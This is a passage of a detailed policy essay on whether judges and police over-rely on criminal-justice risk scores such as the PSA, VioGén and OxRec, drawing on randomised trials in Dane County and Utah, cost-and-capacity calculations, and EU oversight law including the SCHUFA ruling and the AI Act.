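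The trial ran until the end of 2019, and the best-known analyses use 1,891 cases from its first year. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where the commissioner received the printout, and in 69.9 percent of cases where the commissioner had not seen the recommendation. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the score changed a net of about 6 decisions in 100. These counts suggest something different from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's statement that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time.

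The printout made commissioners more likely to follow the PSA's recommendation, whether that was cash bail or release without payment. When the PSA recommended cash bail, commissioners set it in 43 percent of cases without the printout and 52 percent with it. When the PSA recommended release without payment, they still required cash in 15 percent of cases without the printout and 11 percent with it. These shifts offset each other, and exactly 705 people in each group avoided cash bail. Even with the printout, commissioners rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score settles the decision.

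### Did the score reduce errors?

A false positive in this trial is a person who has to post bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe what such a person would have done, so nobody can count the false positives directly. Random assignment offers a way round this. Let *m* be the share of people who would commit a new crime if released without bail. Because chance alone decided who got a printout, *m* should be about the same in both groups. The remaining share, 1 − *m*, consists of people who would stay out of trouble. Some of them go free without bail, which the researchers can see, and the rest are the false positives. When the researchers subtract one group from the other, *m* drops out:

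change in false positives = −(change in the share released without bail who stay out of trouble).

In Imai and colleagues' figures, that share was 52.4 percent without the printout and 53.1 percent with it, so false positives fell by 0.7 percentage points. False negatives, the people released without bail who did commit a new crime, fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. For the false negatives, a rough calculation gives a plausible range from a fall of about five points to a rise of nearly three.

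Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for differences between cases. They found that the printout did not significantly change errors for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. They also estimated that the PSA, if it made the decisions alone, would impose cash bail on more people who did not need it. Collins's remedy for the recruiters, removing people from simple prediction tasks, would therefore have made bail decisions harsher here without clearly preventing more crime. But the commissioners were not especially good at choosing when to overrule the tool, since the printout did not significantly improve their decisions even in the cases where they could have corrected it.

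*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the full 30 months, found somewhat more influence on decisions in risky cases. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent avoided cash bail when the commissioner had the printout, and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. This 13-point gap made no visible difference to public safety. Overall, 28 percent of people in the group with printouts were involved in new criminal activity, and 27 percent in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

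### What the null result does and does not show

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses, for the lack of any effect on crime. One is that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Even Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), published by the tool's promoters, gives values as low as 0.55 for its ability to rank cases in some places, which is barely better than guessing. The other explanation is that bail rarely changes what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave without cash bail but not with it. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented very little misconduct.

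Neither explanation has much to do with whether commissioners substitute the score for their own judgement. If a score were exactly as accurate as the commissioners, they could copy it in every case without changing the error rate. A null result on errors therefore can't show that they are still using their own judgement. The evidence for that is in their decisions, on which the score had a small but real effect.

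The printout's influence may also have been larger than it looks. The same commissioners handled cases with and without a printout, so they could have learned from the printouts how the PSA treats certain kinds of people and applied this in the other cases. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Judges' responses to a score can bias the estimate in other ways too, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to explore how far such biases would shift it. The interim report by Greiner and colleagues also hints at influence, because the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when commissioners had the printout. Perhaps the score gave them a common starting point, even if they often moved away from it.

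### Utah, where judges decide without a hearing

The second randomised trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties where the judge makes the first bail decision without a hearing, so it helps show whether hearings keep judges from relying on a score. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases. The judge read the charges and a police statement of a paragraph or two online, and could also search for a criminal record. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the file also included the PSA.

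| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge set cash bail against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released without bail against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Utah judges disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in more than half of the cases where they saw it. They were much stricter, setting cash bail for 72 percent of the people recommended for release without payment. Yet showing them the score raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County. Having little information in the file and no lawyers did not make the judges rely on the score more heavily.

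The comparison between Utah and Dane County is the closest any of the American research comes to a test of hurried decisions, and its result goes against the paradox. It is only a rough test, because the two places differ in much more than the hearing, and a judge who decides from a file can in principle take as long as necessary.

It is also unclear what the Utah judges relied on instead. Judges under pressure may use shortcuts that predate risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A judge who sets cash bail for everyone on a certain charge will override the PSA often and quickly. A high override rate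 is good evidence that the score has not replaced the judge's decision, but much weaker evidence that the judge has thought about the case.

### Virginia, Kentucky and the quality of overrides

The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. By Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, they found that judges departed from its advice often and predictably. A defendant's age, marital status and employment all helped to predict a more lenient sentence than the tool advised. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. The judges' discretion helped young people, who would have received longer sentences under strict use of the tool. But Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that full compliance would have shortened sentences overall and sent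 fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending.

The tool's influence in Virginia declined over the years. If judges had been slipping into accepting its scores automatically, its influence should have grown. They seem to have treated the score as a second opinion and consulted it less over time. This helps answer the worry that long use of a tool wears down judgement, although the evidence comes from sentencing, which is a central part of a judge's job.

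In Kentucky, Stevenson found in 2018 that risk scores changed how judges set bail, but the change wore off as judges returned to old habits. Alex Albright studied the same state. According to the summary in Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Albright found that judges ignored advice to be lenient more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. The tool was meant to reform the bail system, but releases did not increase overall, and the racial gap in releases widened. Judges were using their own discretion, and the results for Black defendants were worse than if the judges had followed the score.

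A score may have more influence when training and policies change with it. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the PSA in 2014, trained its judges and changed related policies. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports on a study of more than 60,000 people there, which found less use of money bail, more releases and no increase in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures has an interest in the tool's success, and the study measured the combined effect of the reforms, so it can't show how much the score contributed.

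Whether overrides help depends a great deal on the judge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who received cases at random, and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they departed from it. To find out how these judges did so, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm did not use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct.

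Both groups of judges used their own judgement, but only one picked out the details that mattered. Simulations in which an algorithm takes over bail decisions predict large gains partly because so many judges are in the group that did not. It would be useful to know whether the successful judges spent longer on the case reports, because if they did, a shortage of time could make overrides worse without making them rarer.

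### The Pennsylvania tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's courts began using a new sentencing tool in July 2020, ten years after the state legislature ordered one. Pruss conducted 23 interviews, 15 with judges, and found that almost none of the judges paid attention to the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had made a difference. One judge phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe such a tool existed in their county.

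The tool gave judges little to follow. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score. For people the tool rates as low or high risk, the judge's form now contains the words "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background before sentencing. For everyone else it contains "NA". Many judges did not know where on the form to look. Others knew, but thought the reports were useless because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

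Lack of time was one reason judges ignored the tool. A background report can take 60 days or more, and the defendant may have to spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone there for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Probation officers, who do much of the work on these reports, had feared a surge in requests and were relieved when it didn't happen.

This suggests a more careful version of the paradox: people who are short of time tend to do whatever is quickest, and whether that means following the tool depends on how the agency has set up the work. Using the Pennsylvania tool meant more work for busy judges, so they ignored it, whereas busy police officers may accept a risk score because it lets them do less. If this is right, Pennsylvania is poor evidence against substitution in a police station, because judges in Pennsylvania could save time only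 by disregarding the advice.

Pruss's sample is small. She approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most. Their interest should make her main finding more convincing, since even they ignored the tool. The sentencing commission's figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

### Has anyone tested the effect of workload?

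Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". This seems right for the average American judge. The two randomised trials support it, as do the fading influence of risk scores in Virginia and judges' indifference to them in Pennsylvania, and these findings cover different tools and kinds of decision. Arnold Ventures helped to pay for the analysis of both trials, so a funder's bias against the PSA can't explain their results.

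The conclusion does not extend to understaffed courts, because none of these studies varied judges' caseloads or the time they had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on automation bias which found that workload affects how people respond to a tool, and they list such differences as a subject for future study. Ben-Michael and colleagues accounted for each person's age, sex, race, charges, record and scores, but not the length of the hearing or the number of hearings that day.

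If a fifth of the hearings in Dane County took place on overloaded days, and the printout raised agreement by 28 percentage points on those days but had no effect on the others, the average rise would still be 5.6 points. Commissioners would then agree with the PSA in about 98 percent of cases on their busiest days, as high as the acceptance rate among Spanish police. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out, and they are the main reason for thinking that judges are unaffected by the problem.

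The trial could still provide an answer. It randomized who got a printout on both busy and quiet days, so researchers who know how many hearings took place each day could compare the score's effect on busy days with its effect on quiet ones.

### Why might judges differ from police officers?

Spanish police accept about 95 percent of VioGén's scores, at least by the older count. Dane County's commissioners rejected about a quarter of the PSA's recommendations, and Utah's judges rejected more than half. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Spanish officers fill in the form themselves, but the gap is large, and researchers have tested hardly any of the possible reasons.

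The most obvious explanation for judges overruling risk scores is that they also hear from people. The Utah trial partly tested this, and judges without a hearing overruled the PSA even more often, which suggests that the hearing matters less than one might think. The Utah judges did have a police statement, though, and they had not produced the score. Officers may see a score they produced as their own opinion, but no study has tested this by giving them a score that a colleague prepared.

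The rules for disagreeing with a score also differ. A commissioner in Dane County could set the printout aside without the restrictions that VioGén places on officers. Apart from weak evidence on Allegheny County's approval rule, this explanation is untested, because nobody has randomly required some judges but not others to explain their overrides.

Judges may also just dislike advice. One of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed spoke of being "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine volunteered that judges don't want to be told what to do, although none of the nine thought this applied to them. Several judges believed that a tool could help a less experienced colleague. Interviews can't establish how much these views affect decisions.

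Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation. It should mostly discourage judges from being more lenient than the tool advises. That fits Utah, where judges set cash bail against the PSA's advice in about half of all cases, but not Dane County, where most overrides were more lenient than the tool's advice.

All of these comparisons assume that a judge sees the case. Kentucky also has a programme that releases some low-risk defendants without a judge's review. This saves judges' time and may well be sensible for minor charges, where a night in jail can do more harm than an early release. But the programme is designed so that the score and the cutoff replace the judge's decision, and a study of how often judges override the tool would leave these cases out.

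## How can one tell whether a tool is worth having when staff are short?

A risk-assessment tool can make many mistakes and still be an improvement, because the alternative in an understaffed agency is the judgement of overworked people, who never reach some cases. Comparing the tool with an expert who has read the whole file makes sense only if the agency could have hired that expert with the same money.

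Take the two officers from the earlier invented example, who have time to assess 18 of 40 reports fully. Suppose that 10 of the 40 women are in real danger, that a full assessment recognises 80 percent of such cases, and that a tool recognises only 50 percent. If the officers take the reports in the order they arrive, their 18 assessments will cover 4.5 dangerous cases on average, and they will recognise 3.6 of them. The tool would pick out five, because it covers all 40 reports. It catches more dangerous cases than the staff do whenever

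*t* > *a* × *k*,

where *t* is the tool's sensitivity, *a* is the sensitivity of a full assessment and *k* is the share of cases the staff can reach. Here the tool needs a sensitivity of only 36 percent. If the force loses one officer, 18 percent is enough.

So the worse the shortage, the weaker a tool can be and still be better than none. But this test is too lenient, because officers without a tool would start with the reports that look worst, and because a tool that labelled every woman high risk would pass easily. A fair comparison also has to count false positives and include some evidence of how well people do without a tool.

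### Can untrained people match a tool?

Critics of risk-assessment tools often cite *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), which found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A formula that used only two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

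The task was easier than a judge's or an officer's. Each description contained just five facts, all relevant. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas judges may never find out what happened to the people they released.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. They got much the same result with the original defendants. Participants were right 64 percent of the time with feedback and 62 percent without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect that feedback explains why Dressel and Farid's participants did so well, but judging by these figures, it made little difference for those defendants.

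Feedback made a large difference when participants predicted rearrest for violent crime, for which the police had rearrested only 11 percent of defendants. Participants without feedback were right 60 percent of the time, those with feedback 83 percent and COMPAS 89 percent. Someone who predicted that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89 percent of the time. Participants did badly mainly because they expected far too much violence, even though the researchers had told them how rare it was.

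An agency that can supervise only some people needs to know who is riskiest. Lin and colleagues asked participants to judge the risk posed by people on probation, using detailed descriptions that covered matters such as work and drug use. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later returned to jail or prison, compared with 50 percent expected in a random half. The top half ranked by the LSI-R, an established questionnaire, contained 74 percent. In another group, the gap was smaller, with 57 percent for participants and 62 percent for the LSI-R. When the descriptions were short, people ranked defendants about as well as the tools did. The extra facts improved the researchers' statistical models but hardly helped the participants.

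This weakens the assumption that a person with a detailed file will predict better than a 20-question form, but it does not show that an experienced officer would do as badly as the online participants. The descriptions also left out facts that an officer may learn in conversation and that no form covers. None of the participants had a backlog, so the experiments can't show how much worse people's predictions become when they are overworked.

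### The New York bail simulation

Supporters of algorithms often cite *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. If the court jailed as many people as before but let the model choose them, crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) would fall by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could keep crime at the same level and jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people.

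As in the Dane County trial, nobody can observe what people would have done under a different decision. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour suggests how the defendants jailed by the strict judge would have behaved if released. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

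The results also depend on what judges are trying to achieve. If a judge jails someone for a reason other than the predicted risk, the simulation may wrongly count the decision as a mistake. This is less of a problem for bail than for sentencing, because the law limits what a judge may consider when deciding bail. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about judges' aims. By Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting the tool make the decisions where these mistakes occur improved the results, but whether it was better to let it make every decision depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

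The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and in the simulation even this model reduced crime more than the judges did. The reason may be that a formula applies the same weights in every case, while a judge's attention varies. If overwork makes judges even less consistent, a formula would help more in a busy court, but the simulation did not compare busy courts with quiet ones.

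The percentages apply to a court that follows a purpose-built model in every case. In Dane County, the commissioners received a simpler score as advice, often rejected it, and made about as many errors as before. A court that buys a tool but leaves the decision to its judges should expect a result closer to Dane County's than to a 24.7 percent fall in crime.

### Adding up the costs

An agency can compare a tool with its own staff by working out the same sum for each:

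total cost = (false negatives × cost of each) + (false positives × cost of each) + staff time + upkeep.

Staff time covers scoring, reviewing and acting on cases. Upkeep covers software, testing, training and repairs. An agency can put off upkeep for years, as the Dutch probation service did, but the work still has to be done. The tool is worth having if its total for staff time and upkeep is lower than the total for staff working without it.

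To choose a cutoff with this calculation, one only has to decide how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. There is no need to put a price in euros on an injury. The figures for the original Basque scale, which Valdivia and colleagues reproduce, can illustrate this, although they measure only how well the scale sorted 1,081 men by their past violence.

| | Cutoff at 8 | Cutoff at 10 | Cutoff at 12 |
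|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases labelled high risk | 175 | 129 | 78 |
| False negatives | 94 | 140 | 191 |
| False positives | 284 | 151 | 49 |
| All cases labelled high risk | 459 | 280 | 127 |

The columns for 8 and 12 are approximate, because the developers published rounded percentages.

This comparison of cutoffs ignores staff time. Lowering the cutoff from 10 to 8 avoids about 46 false negatives and adds about 133 false positives, so it is worthwhile if a false negative is more than 2.9 times (133 ÷ 46) as bad as a false positive. Raising the cutoff from 10 to 12 adds 51 false negatives and removes 102 false positives, so it is worthwhile only if a false negative is less than twice as bad as a false positive.

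Of these three cutoffs, 10 is the best only for someone who thinks a false negative is between 2 and 2.9 times as bad as a false positive. The developers did not state this ratio, and many people would reject it. A false negative can mean that a woman dies without protection. A false positive can also be serious, if a court bars a man from his home for no good reason, but it often means only an unnecessary patrol.

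The lower cutoff gives the police 179 more high-risk cases to deal with. If the staff time spent on each one counts as much as the other harm from a false positive, the break-even ratio rises from 2.9 to 6.8. If patrols and phone calls prevent only half of the attacks, recognising a dangerous case is worth only half as much, and that ratio doubles.

The Basque data can't show whether the scale identified more severe cases than officers would have found on their own. If the police had picked 127 of the 1,081 men at random, about 32 of them would have been severe cases, compared with 78 using the scale. Officers using their own judgement would surely have done better than chance, but nobody recorded their judgements before they had the score.

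### When capacity sets the cutoff

Now suppose the force can protect only 130 people. A cutoff of 8 would flag 459 cases and a cutoff of 10 would flag 280, so the force has to raise the cutoff to about 12. It then misses about 191 of the 269 severe cases.

How much worse a false negative is than a false positive no longer affects the cutoff. A police chief who thinks it is three times as bad and one who thinks it is a hundred times as bad will both set the cutoff at 12, because neither has the staff to handle a 131st case. The force may present the cutoff as a scientific finding about which men are dangerous, but the number of officers determines it.

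The force can use the same calculation to measure the harm done by the shortage. If it considers a false negative ten times as bad as a false positive, the errors are equivalent to 1,224 false positives at a cutoff of 8 and 1,959 at a cutoff of 12. Having too few places therefore does extra harm equivalent to 735 false positives, which the force can weigh against the cost of creating 329 more places.

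The number of places limits how much a more accurate tool can help. Even a perfect tool would leave 139 of the 269 severe cases without protection, because there are only 130 places. With 280 places, the existing scale would leave 140 unprotected. In this example, roughly doubling capacity and keeping a mediocre tool does about as much for women in danger as switching to a perfect tool, which nobody knows how to build.

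### Better predictions or more staff?

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied this choice mathematically. He defines a prediction-access ratio, which is the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from slightly better predictions. In his simplest model the ratio is roughly

*γ* ÷ *α*,

where *α* is the share of the population the agency can help and *γ* is the square root of the share of variation in people's benefit from help that the predictions explain.

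Suppose the predictions explain 4 percent of the variation, so that *γ* is 0.2, and the agency can help 2 percent of people. The ratio is then 10, which means that helping another 1 percent of the population does about ten times as much good as raising *γ* by 0.01. The agency should therefore expand unless that costs more than ten times as much. Expanding does more good because new places go to people who would otherwise get nothing, while better predictions only improve the choice of who gets the few existing places. The formula is a rule of thumb, since Perdomo's proof fixes the ratio only to within a factor of about four.

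*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies a problem closer to the one police face, which is finding the people at greatest risk. The researchers trained a model on German employment records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay out of work. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year. When the employment office could screen 10 percent of jobseekers, the model found 28 percent of those at risk, while a perfect model could have found at most two-thirds. When the office could screen about 25 percent, the model found 56 percent. To find three-quarters, the office would have to screen about 40 percent.

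The paper calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it is most valuable when an agency can predict almost nothing or when its system is already close to perfect. In between, where most public agencies operate, a small increase in screening capacity usually finds more of the people at risk than an equal increase in the share of variation the model explains. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of these people than the complex model, a loss the office could make up with some extra screening.

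These results favor hiring over software, but they do not apply to every decision police and courts make. Perdomo's results cover only interventions that benefit the people who receive them, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. That assumption is nearly true for a phone call or a patrol past a woman's home, but false for jail, where extra capacity would mean locking up more people who pose little risk. The models also leave out the difference between a salary, paid every year, and a tool whose main cost may come at the start. An agency with a one-off grant may be unable to use it to hire anyone.

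### Scores that nobody can act on

Both models assume that the agency does something for everyone it selects. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers and staff in an English force where this assumption did not hold. The force had adopted automatic risk scores for offenders because budget cuts forced it to set priorities. The score multiplied the chance of reoffending by the harm of a person's past offences, with murder counting 100 and burglary 40.

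The scores uncovered some dangers. A chief inspector described a threat between two brothers that officers had treated as minor until a high score led someone to read the history. The police then put much stricter safeguards in place. But working with one offender could take three to six months, and every few weeks new names appeared at the top of the list. The chief inspector had no policy for choosing between old names and new ones. He relied on gut instinct and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

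The score ranked everyone, but the shortage was so severe that officers had to use their own judgement to decide which high scores to ignore, which is nearly the opposite of substitution. They also worried about blame, because the record would show that the force had received a warning. A score nobody can act on may therefore leave an officer worse off than no score. Most of Marciniak's interviewees were enthusiastic about the system, so colleagues who disliked it may have used it differently.

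The shortage also affected what the police did about the people they chose. Social services had lost funding too, so help with housing or addiction was hard to find, but the police could still make arrests and apply for court orders. Marciniak warns that a force in this position may become very efficient at arresting the people with the highest scores while doing little to prevent future harm.

West Midlands Police, which serves Birmingham and the surrounding area, had problems at an earlier stage. It told its ethics committee that its new model addressed "a capacity issue", since staff could not go through so much data by hand. Two offender management units tested the model from October 2021 to May 2022. *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* (Babuta, 2022) evaluated the trial through interviews and a survey.

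One constable found 900 high-scoring offenders in a single area and did not intend to go through them all. Another waited three to five minutes for the system to load one person's details. At that speed, opening 900 records would take 45 to 75 hours. Officers also complained that the list included people already in prison and left out suspects who had not yet been charged. None of the nine constables and sergeants in the survey found the score useful. Both inspectors did, and one said it had identified young offenders whom nobody was managing. The inspectors had been more closely involved in developing the system, so they may have understood it better or judged it more leniently.

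Babuta concluded that the evidence did not support wider use. The trial shows that a tool can add to the workload it was meant to reduce. It can't show that the scores were wrong, because Babuta did not measure the tool's accuracy and the errors officers reported were their own opinions. The Basque figures suggest that an overlong list can reduce the number of severe cases a force protects. If a force with 130 places keeps the cutoff at 8 and picks people from the 459 names without looking at their scores again, it will protect about 50 severe cases. With a cutoff of 12, it would protect 78.

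### Is prediction the wrong approach?

Some critics object to basing decisions on predictions at all. A prediction can fail to be useful because developers chose the wrong outcome to predict, because the resulting decision does no good, or because the good it does is not what the agency is there to achieve. The critics add that people's lives are hard to predict however much data one collects, that accuracy may differ between groups, and that a score looks objective although people chose the outcome, the data and the cutoff.

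One argument for these tools is that human judgement has most of the same faults. An officer who decides which woman to visit first is also making a prediction, using incomplete information and with no published error rate. Researchers can at least inspect a formula and correct it. Another argument, which follows from Perdomo's work, is that even weak predictions can be good enough to act on when help is scarce and benefits most people. Rambachan and his co-authors would judge public algorithms by their net benefit to society relative to their net cost.

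That is a reasonable standard, but agencies seldom collect the figures it requires. The trial began before West Midlands Police had decided how to measure success. The critics have good reason to say that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it on people, and that a high accuracy figure is not enough.

Their point about what follows from a prediction is harder to answer, because the person at greatest risk is not always the one who would benefit most from help. Police in Marciniak's study noticed a homeless man in a doorway, trying to fill in his housing forms. The sergeant took this as a sign that the man might be ready to accept support. The force's risk score could not have reflected this because it was based on past offences.

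## Do legal duties of human oversight prevent substitution?

European law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Police forces, probation services and courts almost always leave the final step to a person, so the protection depends on how much that person must do for the decision to count as human.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to.

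For police and criminal courts, the relevant rule is usually Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which legislation.gov.uk reproduces under the heading *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020). EU countries must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene. Consent is not an exception, which is sensible because a suspect cannot freely refuse.

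The weak point of both rules is the word "solely". Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough to escape them, so agencies have a reason to add a reviewer who simply approves the output. Data protection authorities read the word more strictly and want the involvement to be meaningful, which means that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to reach a different decision.

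Police in Spain already lack the authority to correct a risk level that is too high. Officers using VioGén may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, and the Basque police have the same rule. If the level is too high, the police may check on the alleged abuser's movements, and the level can't be corrected until the next assessment. He could argue that nobody with the power to lower the level made the decision, although a court would first have to find that the checks affect him significantly.

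According to Green, some regulators advise treating a decision as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. This is a poor test, because officers could pass it by overriding scores at random.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision, even if someone else formally decides. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman after receiving a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

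Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced this probability automatically, so the second condition was easy to meet. For the third, they relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. They concluded that a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

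The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Julián García Marcos, the Basque judge, was in much the same position as the bank when he tried to find out what the police score was based on.

The ruling still allows a country to authorise such scores by law if it also requires sound statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and a right to human intervention.

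### Does the ruling reach police and courts?

The CJEU's answer covers credit agencies under the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive uses almost the same words, so a court could extend the reasoning to police scores. This step may not be necessary for Dutch probation, because *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* applied the GDPR itself to the probation service. It found that the service had never carried out the required privacy assessments for OxRec and three other tools.

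The ruling fits best where one institution produces the score and another decides, as when Dutch probation officers or Basque police send a risk level to a judge. It fits less well where the police act on their own score, because they can, at least in principle, explain that score. It is also unclear whether the Basque score counts as automated. A computer calculated OQ's score, whereas a Basque officer interviews people, judges whether jealousy is "very intense" and could add up the original scale's points by hand.

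It would be hardest to prove that the judge or officer draws strongly on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about what banks do. Nobody has counted how often Spanish judges follow VioGén. A Dutch court might even reach different conclusions about two numbers in the same report, because officers seem to rely on OxRec more for violent reoffending than for general reoffending.

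The CJEU also accepted fairly weak evidence of reliance, because banks might have refused many of the same people without the score. If courts accept a high rate of agreement as proof of reliance, Article 22 will sometimes apply to decisions that people made using their own judgement, but if courts require a comparison with decisions made without the score, few claimants will be able to provide one.

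### The AI Act and its deadlines

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that police use to assess the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim of crime, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. VioGén and OxRec fit these descriptions if they count as AI.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

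The Act also bans some systems that predict crime solely from profiling. The Dutch inspectors write that OxRec looks at first sight like a banned system, but they class it as high-risk because the officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the new date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. The inspectors therefore give 2030 as the date for OxRec, which officers have used since 2018.

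The exemption gives agencies a reason to neglect old tools. A probation service that substantially changes its software in 2028 would have to meet the new duties at once, while one that leaves its software unchanged has until 2030. The Dutch errors lasted so long because of a lack of upkeep.

The inspectors noted that one duty already applied, which was to ensure that staff know enough about AI to use it responsibly. The July amendment weakened that duty, so agencies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

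### Is OxRec artificial intelligence?

The Dutch probation service says that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while officers use it. The inspectors disagree, and they are clearly right on this point, because under the Act's definition an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) add in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that most machine-learning systems now in use don't adapt either.

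A more difficult requirement is that the system infer from its input how to generate an output. OxRec's developers chose the characteristics and used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s, to calculate a weight for each one from the records of Swedish prisoners. The inspectors call this machine learning because the weights come from cases with known outcomes.

The main counterargument is that a person fixes the structure of a Cox regression in advance and the computer only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network can learn from the data that young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that a common spam-filtering method also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Researchers usually distinguish statistics from machine learning by purpose, with statistics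 used for explanation and machine learning for prediction, and OxRec is used for prediction.

Bijlsma and colleagues leave the question open. The European Commission favours a broad definition in its guidelines, but these are not binding, and the CJEU will ultimately decide. A broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one would exclude risk scores in criminal justice, a field the Act lists as high-risk.

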